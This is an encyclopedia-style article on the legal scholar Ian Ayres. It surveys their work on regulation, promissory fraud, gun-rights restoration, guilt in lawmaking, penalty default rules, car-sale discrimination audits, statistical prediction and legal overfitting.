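# Ian Ayres: law, economics and the argument about AI liability

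## Education, posts and range of work

Ian Ayres (born 1959) is an American lawyer and economist at Yale, where they hold the Oscar M. Ruebhausen chair at the law school and a professorship at the School of Management. Ayres, who uses the pronoun "they", has worked on contracts, discrimination, incentives and statistical prediction, and since 2024 on liability for harm caused by AI programs. According to an American Bar Foundation profile with text from Yale, their two most cited law review articles are a 1989 paper on the terms the law supplies when a contract leaves them out and a 1991 study of race and sex discrimination in car sales. General readers are more likely to know *Super Crunchers*, a bestseller about prediction from data, or stickK.com, a site Ayres co-founded where people stake money on meeting their own goals.

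Most of this work belongs to law and economics, which studies legal rules through the incentives they create and the resulting costs and benefits. When a bus rider does not pay the fare, a conventional lawyer asks whether the rider broke the rule and what the penalty is, while someone in law and economics first asks what the rule leads riders to do. If the fare is $3, the fine is $100, and inspectors catch one free ride in fifty, riding free costs $2 on average, so a rider who thinks only of money will not pay. The city could raise the fine above $150 or hire enough inspectors to catch more than three free rides in a hundred. But inspectors must be paid, and a heavy fine is hard on the few riders who get one. The analyst weighs those costs against what the extra fares would pay for, and may conclude that the city should tolerate some free riding. The answer depends on which costs the analyst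 counts, an issue that comes up again below in Ayres's essay on guilt.

### Career

Ayres grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, and earned a BA in Russian studies and economics from Yale in 1981, a law degree from Yale in 1986 and a doctorate in economics from MIT in 1988. The doctorate was in industrial organization (the study of how firms compete) and econometrics (statistical methods for economic data), according to the Ayres entry in Justia's directory of lawyers. Ayres clerked for Judge James K. Logan of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, began teaching at Northwestern in 1987, and was a research fellow of the American Bar Foundation, a Chicago institute for empirical research on law. Ayres then became a professor at Stanford and took a chair at Yale in 1994.

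Profiles of Ayres give different titles, mainly because they date from different years. Justia lists Ayres as holding Yale's William K. Townsend chair from 1994 to 2021 and the Ruebhausen chair since. The University of Chicago Law Review's author page, *Ian Ayres*, gives the Ruebhausen title for an essay in volume 93, published in 2026. Ayres became deputy dean of the law school in 2020, and some profiles still list that post, but the term has probably ended. Yair Listokin had been deputy dean for three years when Yale named Listokin interim dean in 2025, according to Tipping the Scales' *Yale Law School Names Yair Listokin as Interim Dean*, so Ayres had left the job by about 2022 unless the school had two deputy deans at once. Book counts also vary with the date of the profile. Penguin Random House's *Ian Ayres* lists ten, while the American Bar Foundation counts a 2020 book on guns as the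 twelfth. *Retirement Guardrails*, written with Quinn Curtis, came out in 2023, bringing the total to at least thirteen.

Ayres edited the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* from 2002 to 2009 and was elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2006. They have also written a column for *Forbes*, contributed to the *New York Times*' Freakonomics blog and given commentaries on the public radio program *Marketplace*. As a lawyer, Ayres helped persuade a court to vacate a client's death sentence in an Illinois post-conviction proceeding, a challenge that comes after the ordinary appeals.

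### Uncooperative firms and insincere promises

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), which Ayres wrote with the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, addresses a long-running debate over whether regulators should punish firms or persuade them. Punishing every violation is expensive and antagonizes firms that are willing to comply, but relying on persuasion alone encourages unwilling firms to cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite propose that regulators base each step on the firm's latest conduct. The regulator starts with advice and, if the firm does not cooperate, moves to a warning, a civil penalty, prosecution and finally revocation of the firm's license. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator returns to milder measures.

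The reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games, in which a player often does well by cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. A firm that will face the same inspector for years can lose more in later rounds than it gains by cheating today. The harshest sanctions have much of their effect without being used, because firms take advice more seriously when it comes from an inspector who could close the plant. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that friendly regulators can come to serve the industry, so they wanted public-interest groups to have the regulator's information and take part in its negotiations with firms.

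The scheme works only if the regulator can detect noncooperation and is willing to use the top sanction. Few governments will shut the only hospital in a town, and the hospital's managers know it. Starting with advice is also a poor plan where the first violation could be a disaster.

In *Insincere Promises* (2005), Ayres and the contracts scholar Gregory Klass ask how a promise can be a lie, since a promise is about the future and is neither true nor false when the speaker makes it. But a roofer who promises to mend a roof by June ordinarily also conveys an intention to do the work. If the roofer has no such intention, that message is false, and the customer can sue for promissory fraud as well as for breach of contract. Damages for breach usually give the customer the value of the mended roof, while a fraud claim can add punitive damages.

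The economic case for this extra liability is that a false signal of intention leads customers to rely too much on a promise. They decide how much to rely on it (whether to turn away other roofers, say) by how likely performance seems. Ayres and Klass treat the message about intention as a default that the parties can replace, for instance with a contract that lets the roofer either do the work or pay a set sum. They also warn courts not to infer from a breach that the promisor lied, since people who meant to perform sometimes change their minds. The book won the 2006 Scribes award for legal scholarship. Its doctrine requires a speaker who can have intentions and misrepresent them, and Ayres and Jack Balkin later argued that AI programs lack intentions.

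### Gun rights and the petition process

Ayres and Fredrick Vars of the University of Alabama have looked for ways to reduce gun deaths without restricting most gun owners. Suicides account for more than half of American gun deaths, and their book *Weapon of Choice* (2020) includes a proposal to let people who fear their own suicidal impulses add their names to the list that dealers check before a sale.

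In 2025 Ayres and Vars turned to people whom federal law bars from having guns, chiefly those convicted of felonies or committed to a mental institution. The Supreme Court had called such bans "presumptively lawful" in *Heller* (2008). Its *Bruen* decision (2022) then required governments to defend gun laws with historical analogies, and lower courts struggled to decide whether the bans survived. Several justices were uneasy that the bans are permanent and involve no judgment of the individual. *The Coming Assault on Categorical Gun Prohibitions* (Ayres and Vars, 2025) proposed individual assessments at two points. Judges would make an express finding of dangerousness when they sentence or commit someone, and the person could later petition to regain their gun rights under section 925(c) of the Gun Control Act.

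That petition process was already in law, but Congress had disabled it in 1992 by forbidding the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to spend money on it. Ayres and Vars asked Congress to restart it, but also noted that the Attorney General could do so without Congress. The statute gives the Attorney General the decision, and the spending ban named only the ATF, so other staff could do the work. The Justice Department took that route. It withdrew the job from the ATF in March 2025, proposed in July to give it to the Office of the Pardon Attorney, and issued a final rule in August 2026. The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the department, but does not prove that it did.

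The Department of Justice's *Application for Relief from Disabilities Imposed by Federal Laws* (2026) records that a gun-safety group objected to the workaround, arguing that the appropriations laws also forbid moving the ATF's functions elsewhere. The department replied that section 925(c) itself authorizes the Attorney General to set up a process. Kris Brown, president of the gun-control group Brady, doubts the people who will run it. Richer (2026) reported Brown's complaint in *Justice Department creates a new pathway to restore gun rights* that the administration had already restored gun rights to convicted domestic abusers and violent January 6 rioters.

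Ayres and Vars mostly liked the 2025 proposal. Its presumption against restoring rights was permanent for violent offenders, lasted ten years after the sentence for drug traffickers and people with domestic-violence misdemeanors, and lasted five years for most other felons. In a second essay, which the University of Chicago Law Review published online, they objected that the proposal never mentioned suicide. They wanted a drug test and a mental-health certificate from every applicant, and regular reports on whether people who regain their rights later commit crimes.

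Ayres and Vars also checked the department's arithmetic. The department planned to cover $20 million in first-year costs with a $20 fee, which would require a million applicants. Fifty full-time staff would then have about six minutes for each file. Ayres and Vars expected closer to 100,000 applications and promised the government $10,000 if they were wrong. The final rule estimates about 330,000 a year, according to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. With the same fifty staff, that would allow about eighteen minutes for each file.

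The Department of Justice has capped the first rounds, so nobody will learn soon whose forecast was better. According to the launch schedule in its *Federal Firearm Rights Restoration*, the department opened the process to invited candidates in September 2026 and to the first 5,000 members of the public on November 4, with 500 more places in January 2027.

In August 2025 the government cited the revived petition process when it urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case of a Utah woman who had lost her gun rights over an old fraud conviction, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Restoration of firearm rights after conviction*. Ayres and Vars had argued that a working process would protect the bans from constitutional challenges in this way, but the public could not apply for another fifteen months.

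### Guilt as a substitute for enforcement, and as a cost

The bus rider in the earlier example thinks only of money. Many real riders also feel bad about not paying, and Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2026) include that feeling in their analysis in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*. Joseph Bankman teaches law at Stanford and Daniel Hemel at New York University. In their usage, guilt needs no audience, while shame arises when other people see the wrong. Both deter people from breaking rules without the need for inspectors. But people who break the rule anyway suffer, and the essay counts that suffering as a loss to society like any other.

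In a February 2025 draft, Ayres and colleagues work this out for littering. They separate the guilt that comes from doing something wrong, whatever the law is, from the additional guilt of breaking a law. Where littering is illegal, a person litters only if

B > M + L + pF

B is the benefit to the litterer, M is the moral guilt, L is the extra guilt from breaking the law, and pF is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. (M and L simplify the draft's notation.) Suppose B is 3, the litter does 6 units of harm to others, L is 1, passing the law costs 1, and nobody enforces it. Whether the law is worth having then depends entirely on moral guilt.

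| Moral guilt (M) | Without the law | With the law | Net effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | People litter | People litter and feel worse | −2 |
| From 2 to just under 3 | People litter | People stop | +4 to almost +5 |
| 3 or more | Nobody litters | Nobody litters | −1 |

The law is worthwhile only in the middle row, where M is 2. There it prevents 6 units of harm and 2 of guilt; subtracting 3 for lost benefit and 1 for the legislation leaves a net gain of 4. In the top row, the law adds guilt without changing anyone's behavior, and in the bottom row, conscience already prevents the harm.

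Guilt can therefore count for or against a rule. Nearly half of New York City's bus riders do not pay, and Ayres and colleagues raise the option of dropping the fare, which would end both the violations and the guilt. It would also end the revenue from riders who do pay, so guilt seems likely to decide the question only when the other arguments are closely balanced. Guilt counts in favor of a ban on texting while driving, because most people already think the practice is wrong, and a ban that stops them prevents guilt as well as crashes. Guilt also reduces the need for policing by deterring some people on its own, but it increases the benefit of each violation that the police do prevent.

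A reply in the *Michigan State Law Review*, *Guilt Used for Lawmaking is Heterogeneous and Dynamically Dependent*, makes two objections. One is that the model gives everybody the same capacity for guilt, when people plainly differ. Ayres and colleagues had anticipated this and report that a separate working paper reaches the same results with a mixed population. A legislature would still have a harder job than the table suggests, because the same law will stop some people and only make others feel worse. The legislature would need to know roughly how many of each there are.

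The other, deeper objection is that making an act illegal can persuade people that it is wrong, which raises the moral guilt they later feel about it. In the littering example with M at 1.5, the law fails at first, at a cost of 2. If it gradually lifts M to 2, people stop littering, and society saves 4.5 in the second period compared with never having passed the law. A one-period model would therefore reject a law that benefits society over two periods. How often this happens depends on how strongly law changes people's morals, and the evidence in the reply is thin, consisting of one finding of a "modest" effect and a 1963 survey in which people said they would think worse of heavy smoking if the legislature made it a crime.

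## Rules for incomplete contracts and tests for discrimination

### Why contracts have gaps

A contract that covered every possible event would cost more to write than most deals are worth. A grain seller and a buyer may leave out port strikes, for example, because strikes are rare and lawyers are expensive. If a strike then delays the grain, a court has to decide who bears the loss. Contract law supplies default rules for such cases, which apply unless the parties have agreed on other terms. Mandatory rules, however, apply whatever the parties write.

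The usual advice in the 1980s was to fill a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have chosen, which spares them the trouble of writing it. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales of goods that nearly every American state has adopted, does this for price. If the parties do not set one, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, calls such defaults "majoritarian" or "market-mimicking".

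In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner pointed to another reason for gaps. Sometimes one party notices a gap but keeps quiet because raising the subject would reveal information that the other side could use in bargaining. If the default favors that party, it has no reason to speak. Ayres and Gertner therefore proposed that lawmakers sometimes choose a penalty default, a term that at least one party would not want, to make that party reveal what it knows or write its own term. They found an example in the UCC's treatment of quantity. A court will fill in a missing price but will not enforce a deal that leaves out the quantity. The default quantity is in effect zero, which neither side wants, so buyers and sellers state the quantity themselves. They already know it, while a judge could find it out only at some expense.

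### Hadley v. Baxendale

The standard example of a penalty default is the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill's crankshaft broke, and a carrier was late delivering it to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The mill stood idle, and its owners sued for the lost profits. The court refused to award them because a late shaft would not ordinarily stop a mill and the carrier did not know of the special circumstances. The case established that someone who breaks a contract owes only for losses that were foreseeable when the parties made it.

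An example with invented numbers shows how this limit can lead customers to reveal information. Suppose a carrier has 100 customers. A late package costs 90 of them $100 each and the other ten $2,000 each, but the carrier cannot tell which are which. With ordinary handling, 10% of packages are late. Careful handling costs $20 more per package and reduces that to 2%. This saves low-loss customers an average of $8 per package, which is less than the extra $20, and high-loss customers $160. Ideally, only the ten high-loss customers' packages would get careful handling. Competition keeps the carrier's prices equal to its costs, including the damages it expects to pay.

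If the carrier owes everyone full damages, the average loss from a late package is $290. Care then saves the carrier $23.20 per package, so it handles all 100 carefully. That wastes $12 on each of the 90 low-loss packages. A low-loss shipper could agree to a $100 limit on damages and pay $15.80 less. But if negotiating a special term costs $30 in time and trouble, no low-loss shipper gains by being the first to ask.

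Now suppose the default limits damages to $100. A high-loss shipper who doesn't declare the risk bears an average uncompensated loss of $190. Declaring it and buying full cover adds $50 to the price, so the shipper saves $140 before the cost of negotiating. If negotiating costs $30, all ten high-loss shippers declare the risk, and the carrier takes care with exactly the packages that need it.

| Default and cost of speaking up | Who speaks up | Negotiation | Careful handling | Losses from delay | Total cost |
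|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages, $30 | Nobody | $0 | $2,000 | $580 | $2,580 |
| $100 limit, $30 | Ten high-loss shippers | $300 | $200 | $1,300 | $1,800 |
| $100 limit, $150 | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $2,900 | $2,900 |

In the last row, telling the carrier about a high potential loss costs more than the $140 it would save. The high-loss shippers therefore say nothing, their packages get ordinary handling, and the parties as a group are worse off under the limit than they would be under full damages.

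High-loss shippers may also keep quiet because they fear a higher price. A shipper who admits that a delay would cost $2,000 reveals how much prompt delivery is worth to them, and a carrier without competitors can charge for that. In the example, a markup of more than $110 on top of the $30 cost of negotiating would make silence the better choice. Ayres and Gertner took up this kind of strategic silence in a 1992 sequel. Barry Adler later showed that customers with private information may stay silent even when they have the market power themselves. But in *Hadley reprise*, Adler agreed with Ayres and Gertner that a penalty default can still separate high-loss customers from low-loss ones in some circumstances, perhaps many.

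### Do penalty defaults exist?

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had doubted the information argument for *Hadley* since at least *Contract Remedies* (1997). In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), he went further and called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". This is hard to dismiss in the shipping example, because 90 of the 100 shippers are content with the $100 limit, so a court that only wanted to give most parties what they would choose would adopt the same rule. The missing-quantity rule is a better candidate for a penalty default, since it gives the parties a result that neither wanted.

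Ayres replied the same year in *Ya-Huh* (2006), which discusses dozens of defaults, proposed or already in the law, that push parties to reveal information. He also answered the economist Eric Maskin, who had set aside existing law and asked whether penalty defaults have a sound rationale in theory. Ayres had clashed with Posner before, over Posner's 2003 judgment that economic analysis had failed to explain contract law. Ayres called this a straw man, saying that modern scholars were no longer trying to predict existing doctrine. If that is right, the value of the penalty default does not depend on how many courts already use it.

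Posner claims that there are no penalty defaults, so one real example is enough to refute him. Michelle Boardman's *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (2013) examines a possible example: courts read an ambiguous contract against the party who drafted it, and they do this most often to insurers. Boardman considers whether this rule is mandatory, whether it is just what most parties would want, and whether it interprets words instead of filling gaps. She concludes that it is a penalty default, and many judges do apply it to punish vague drafting.

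But Boardman also thinks the rule works badly. Insurers can tolerate the penalty as long as it falls on their competitors too and policyholders pay for it through higher premiums. Even when an insurer redrafts a clause, it is hard to inform policyholders, and the rule sometimes leaves them understanding less. She expects similar trouble in other standard-form consumer contracts. Under *Hadley*, a business has to mention a fact it already knows, which is a much easier task.

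Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott doubt the larger project of writing defaults for everyone. According to an abstract in the Florida State University Law Review, they argue that most supposed defaults are vague standards that do more harm than good, and that lawmakers lack the competence to write defaults that suit most contracts. Schwartz and Scott (2016) returned to the criticism ten years later. It applies especially to penalty defaults, because a lawmaker using one has to know who holds the information and what it costs them to disclose it. In the shipping example, the $100 limit saves $780 if disclosure costs $30 but loses $320 if it costs $150.

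### How parties may opt out

The law partly determines how hard it is for parties to replace a default with another term. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) calls the conditions they must meet "altering rules". For example, under the UCC, a merchant's sale includes by default a warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller who intends to exclude this warranty has to mention "merchantability" or use a phrase such as "with all faults"; otherwise the warranty still applies.

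Ayres also finds altering rules outside the law. A Thai restaurant Ayres goes to serves mild food by default, and customers who do not look Asian seem to have to say more to get spicy food. Ayres once insisted on very, very spicy food and got a dish the server later rated "only a three". Using the Thai phrase *phet maak* has worked better.

Making it as easy as possible to opt out of a default would help in the shipping example, but Ayres gives two reasons to make it harder. The first is error, since people may sign away a protection without noticing, or a court may misread what they agreed to. A lawmaker can require clear wording or use what Ayres calls a "train-and-test" rule, under which people must learn what the default gives them and show that they understand it before they can give it up. Such a rule would address Boardman's worry about uninformed consumers, but it would slow the sale.

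The other reason is harm to outsiders or to the parties themselves. Where the harm is too small to justify a ban, lawmakers can deliberately make opting out difficult, so that only people with a strong reason will do it. Ayres calls this a "sticky default". Lawmakers need to use it carefully, because the difficulty that deters careless choices will also deter some people who have good reasons to opt out.

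### The car-buying experiments

Like the carrier, a car dealer does not know how much a customer is willing to pay, but the dealer can see the customer's race and sex and may use them as a guide. In "Fair Driving" (1991), Ayres investigated this in Chicago with an audit study, in which matched testers follow the same script so that differences in treatment can be traced to race or sex. According to a summary in Ayres (1995), dealers asked white women for a markup over cost that was 40% higher than white men's. They asked black men for more than double the white men's markup, and black women for more than triple.

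In a larger follow-up study, *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres and Siegelman report 306 negotiations by 38 testers at 153 Chicago-area dealerships. A white man and one other tester visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model. The testers were 28 to 32 years old, had three or four years of education after high school, and arrived in similar clothes and similar rented cars. They told the dealer they could arrange their own financing, so the risk of an unpaid loan gave the dealer no reason to charge more. The testers did not know the study was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit.

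The script also set the bidding. The tester let the dealer make the first offer, waited five minutes, and countered with the researchers' estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. In some tests, each later bid split the difference, so that after a bid of $10,000 and a reply of $12,000 the tester would offer $11,000. In the others, the tester raised each bid by a fifth of the gap between it and the sticker price. Each test ended without a purchase, when the dealer tried to accept a bid or refused to go on.

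| Testers | Number | Dealer's average profit on first offer | Dealer's average profit on final offer | Final gap with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 18 | $1,019 | $564 | – |
| White women | 7 | $1,127 | $657 | $92 |
| Black women | 8 | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| Black men | 5 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

The gap for white women could be due to chance, but the gaps for black testers are too large for that. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was better than the final offer the other tester got after bargaining.

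Black women received the worst offers in the 1991 study, while black men did in the larger one. Each of these groups had only five to eight testers, so one person's manner could matter a good deal, and the ranking is less secure than the finding that black testers did worse. Ayres and Siegelman checked for the influence of individual testers and found little. Some appeared in the dollar profits on final offers, but the gaps for black testers remained.

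### Dislike or guesses about the buyer

Dealers might charge some groups more because they dislike dealing with them, or because they expect, rightly or wrongly, that members of those groups will pay more. Economists call the second practice statistical discrimination. It involves no dislike, but a buyer still pays more because of race or sex.

Ayres and Siegelman looked for signs of dislike among owners, salespeople and other customers. Black testers did no better with black salespeople or at black-owned dealerships, though the researchers could identify only nine of these dealerships. Salespeople spent about 41 minutes with the other testers and 36 with white men, the opposite of what one would expect if they wanted to avoid the other testers. But testers heard hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of visits. Black testers also received final offers about $600 lower in all-black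 neighborhoods than in all-white ones. One would expect this if dealers feared the reactions of white customers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Other evidence also suggests that dealers were guessing what customers would pay. They opened at the full sticker price with 29% of the other testers and only 9% of white men. In a consumer survey at the time, 61% of black respondents and 31% of white respondents believed that the sticker price was not negotiable, so a dealer who opened high with black customers would more often have found someone ready to pay. Some dealerships earned up to half their profit from a tenth of their sales, and trying a very high markup on everyone in a group can be profitable even if only a few members will pay it. This may also explain why competition did not end the practice, since a dealer who posted one fair price would lose those high-markup sales.

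Statistical discrimination, in which dealers use race to guess about a buyer, does not explain everything either. Black testers who went to suburbs where few black people lived showed they were willing to shop around, yet they got no better offers there. Testers who countered at the dealer's own cost showed they knew the market, but the average gap for black testers grew during the bargaining. Ayres and Siegelman leaned toward statistical discrimination but said their data did not strongly support any single theory.

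Economists Meghan Busse, Ayelet Israeli and Florian Zettelmeyer later found a clearer pattern at repair shops when they compared telephone quotes given to men and women. According to The Dish's *Discrimination On The Lot* (2013), shops quoted women more when callers named no price, probably because they assumed women knew less about prices. The difference disappeared when callers named a price they expected to pay. But a telephone quote is a much simpler exchange than forty minutes in a showroom, and the study compared men with women, between whom the car tests had found only a small gap.

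### Critics and evidence from real sales

The economist James Heckman has criticized audit studies in general, at first in work with Siegelman. Researchers cannot assign race at random, so they match testers on the traits they think relevant, and they may miss one that sellers notice. Ayres and Siegelman replied that matching is easier for a car sale than for a job interview, where an employer judges many more qualities. The gap in first offers also supports their finding, because dealers made those offers before the testers had bargained.

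Still, Ayres later conceded part of the point. *Race effects on eBay* (2015), which he wrote with Mahzarin Banaji and Christine Jolls, acknowledges that a study with live testers can hardly rule out differences in their demeanor. They instead auctioned baseball cards on eBay, using photographs that showed only a hand holding the card. Cards held in a dark-skinned hand sold for about 20% less than those in a light-skinned hand.

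Heckman also objected that an audit measures how the average seller treats a buyer who arrives at random. Real buyers can go elsewhere, so what they lose depends on the dealers they end up buying from. In a 1996 study, Pinelopi Goldberg examined the prices buyers reported paying in the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey and found no statistically significant difference between the average prices paid by white and minority buyers. But prices varied more among black buyers, with those near the top of the range paying more than comparable white buyers and those near the bottom paying less. Goldberg argued that this pattern fits the audit results, since a dealer facing such a varied group has reason to start high and let the harder bargainers talk the price down. The survey may also have been too imprecise to detect a modest gap, because income and other personal characteristics did not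 predict prices either.

Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso did find a gap in a much larger set of sales records. Their paper, *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, reports that black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2% more than others when they bought offline. Differences in buyers' income, education and how easily they could shop around accounted for 65% of that gap. On a $20,000 car, the gap would be about $400, with about $140 unexplained, far below the $1,101 for black men in the audits. Minority buyers who used an online buying service paid nearly the same as white buyers, which suggests that much of the disadvantage arises in face-to-face bargaining.

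These results are compatible because the audits and the sales records measure different things. Ayres and Siegelman made every tester bargain in the same way and warned that ordinary buyers might do better or worse. Sales records reflect whatever buyers did to get a better price, and they leave out people who gave up on buying. So the audits are good evidence that Chicago dealers treated similar customers differently around 1990, but they don't reliably show how much more black buyers paid in the end.

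Ayres brought the car studies together in *Pervasive Prejudice?* (2001), with replies to critics and a chapter on completed sales. At the one dealership whose records Ayres examined, black buyers paid roughly $400 to $500 more than white buyers. The book also includes a study of bail, done with the economist Joel Waldfogel, that needed no testers. Bail bondsmen in New Haven charged black men a lower fee per dollar of bail than white men. Bondsmen lose money when a defendant flees, so the lower fee suggests that they saw less risk of flight among black men at the bail set. This in turn suggests that judges had set bail for black men higher than was needed to bring them back to court. The inference holds only if judges set bail to make defendants return to court, not to keep people they considered dangerous in jail.

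## Statistical prediction and commitment contracts

In the bail study, Ayres used the fees that bondsmen charged to question judges' decisions. In *Super Crunchers* (2007), he questions expert judgment more generally, arguing that regressions and randomized trials often give better answers than experience and intuition. Publishers Weekly lists medical diagnosis, air fares, screenwriting and online dating among the fields the book covers. No doctor can remember some 11,000 diseases, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Calculated Decisions* highlights the book's account of Isabel, a database that helps doctors with diagnosis.

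A regression uses past cases to estimate how an outcome changes with each of several factors. A randomized trial assigns people to different treatments by chance, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. In the car-buying audits, Ayres had to match testers by hand, but a company with a website can randomize thousands of visitors. Ayres used this method to choose a title for *Super Crunchers*, running Google ads with two possible titles, as Farrelly (2008) recounts in *The Predictive Power of Statistics*. In a review of the book, Cheng writes that researchers had known for years that statistical models can beat experts. By 2007, more businesses and professions were using these models.

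### The Bordeaux equation

The book opens with Orley Ashenfelter, a Princeton economist who predicts the price of mature red Bordeaux from the weather. Young Bordeaux is harsh, so tasters have to guess how good it will be years later. Ashenfelter (2007), in *Predicting the Quality and Prices of Bordeaux Wines*, instead fits this equation to 27 vintages from 1952 to 1980:

log(price) = constant + 0.0238 × age + 0.616 × temperature − 0.00386 × harvest rain + 0.00117 × winter rain

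Age is in years. Temperature is the average from April to September in degrees Celsius, harvest rain is the total for August and September in millimeters, and winter rain is the total for the preceding October to March. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the price, adding to the right-hand side multiplies the price. One extra degree adds 0.616, which makes the wine about 85% more expensive. An extra 100 mm of rain at harvest lowers the price by about 32%, while the same amount in winter raises it by about 12%. Each year of age adds about 2.4%. A vintage with a summer one degree warmer and 100 mm less harvest rain than an otherwise identical vintage should sell for about 2.7 times as much.

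Age alone explains 21% of the variation in the logarithm of price between vintages, and age and weather together explain 83%. Ashenfelter also found that buyers of young wine seemed to ignore the weather. The table compares four vintages, with prices relative to the average for 1961, 1962, 1964 and 1966.

| Vintage | Predicted price | Auction price in 1972 | Auction price in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
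| 1962 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 1964 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1967 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 1969 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

In 1972 the four vintages sold for nearly the same price. By 1979 the two from years with poor weather had fallen to the predicted level. The match is less exact in other years (by 1989 the 1967s were down to 0.27). The table is also not a true forecast, because Ashenfelter fitted the equation to other price data for the same vintages.

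The 1989 and 1990 vintages were a better test, because Ashenfelter had to commit to a prediction before the wines matured. Both summers were much warmer than those in the equation's data, so Ashenfelter asked the statistician Lincoln Moses whether he could safely apply it to them. Moses suggested checking whether the equation had worked for the last vintage with extreme weather. That was 1961, which had the driest harvest season in Bordeaux's history and produced superb wine, though it was also one of the 27 vintages in the data. Moses also suggested looking at warmer regions that grow similar grapes. California's Napa Valley was normally at least as warm as Bordeaux had been in 1989 and 1990, and it made good red wine. In 1991 Ashenfelter predicted that both vintages would be outstanding. Many wine writers disagreed at the time but later agreed with him.

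The equation predicted the price of the 1982 vintage poorly. The weather that year was good but not exceptional, yet by 2007 the wine was selling for two or three times as much as the 1989s and 1990s. Ashenfelter thinks some buyers wanted it as a status symbol, and that kind of demand is hard to predict from rainfall.

### A model against Supreme Court experts

In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004), Martin, Quinn and colleagues compared a model's predictions with those of experts. Before the Supreme Court heard argument in the cases of its 2002 term, they published both sets of predictions about whether it would affirm or reverse the lower court. The 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice, predicted cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as its subject, the type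 of party appealing and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative.

The researchers built the model from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. It consisted of classification trees, each a series of questions that ends in a prediction. The first question in Justice O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. That prediction was right in a case about race in undergraduate admissions at the University of Michigan and wrong in one about admissions at its law school. The two cases were identical on all six facts the model used, so it made the same predictions for both.

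| | Case outcomes predicted correctly | Justices' votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Experts | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The experts predicted votes slightly better than the model but case outcomes less well, largely because they were worst at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. They did better than the model on technical questions of procedure. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

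The model's 75% is less impressive than it looks. The Court usually takes a case to reverse the lower court's decision, and Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, puts the appealing party's historical success rate at 66% or more. Always predicting a win for that party would therefore normally beat the experts' 59.1%. When Martin and colleagues took the experts' majority view on each case and made an allowance for ties, the experts' score rose to 64.7%, and the remaining gap between them and the model could have been due to chance.

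Later work supports combining people's forecasts. Stiglitz (2026) reports in *The Predictable Court* that crowds of human forecasters had consistently beaten algorithms at predicting judicial decisions. Stiglitz then trained a new model on fifteen years of Supreme Court data, and it correctly predicted 82% of outcomes for the term that began in 2024. However, an abstract on language models in beSpacific's *Predicting the Court* attributes much of their accuracy on votes to the justices' usual ideological alignment. So Ayres was right that a crude model can beat individual experts, but a group of people is harder to beat.

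### The copied passages

David Leonhardt reviewed *Super Crunchers* for the *New York Times* in September 2007 and found two sentences about a sick boy nearly identical to ones he had published in the paper the year before. The Yale Daily News then found nine passages that matched or closely resembled sentences in the *Times* and four other publications. Only one matched word for word, and in the others Ayres had changed or left out a few words. In one of these, a *Times* reporter had called the fit of Ashenfelter's equation "remarkably snug", and Ayres called it "remarkably tight" in an otherwise very similar sentence.

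Ayres apologized for not using quotation marks and promised to correct later printings. They also said the book's endnotes, which cited sources for the material, were proper citation for a popular book. Yale Law School accepted this and found no sign of intent. Steven Brill, who taught journalism at Yale, called the omission an error but not plagiarism, because readers could find the sources in the endnotes. Alfred Guy, who ran Yale College's writing center, said it would be wrong in academic work but that standards for popular books might differ.

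In Dorf on Law's *Harvard Law 3, Yale Law 1* (2007), the law professor Michael Dorf is more critical of the apology. He argues that lost quotation marks can explain a sentence copied exactly, but not one with a few words changed. He suspects that a research assistant changed the words, but admits this is speculation. Ayres's three assistants said that any errors were inadvertent, and Ayres declined to comment on how they had happened.

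### Noise in precedents

Ashenfelter's equation uses four variables to explain the prices of 27 vintages. With twenty more variables, it would fit the old prices almost perfectly but probably predict new ones worse, because it would treat accidents of those 27 years as causes. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Legal Overfitting* (Ayres and Listokin, 2026) argues that judges and lawyers make the same mistake with precedents.

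They assume that past decisions contain some noise. A court may have received a weak brief, for example, or made a mistake. A judge who tries to reconcile every decision needs a reason for each odd one. Suppose nine courts allow a critic to quote a page of a novel and a tenth court does not. If the tenth critic happened to write for a newspaper, the judge may conclude that newspapers have less freedom to quote, even though the tenth court simply got it wrong.

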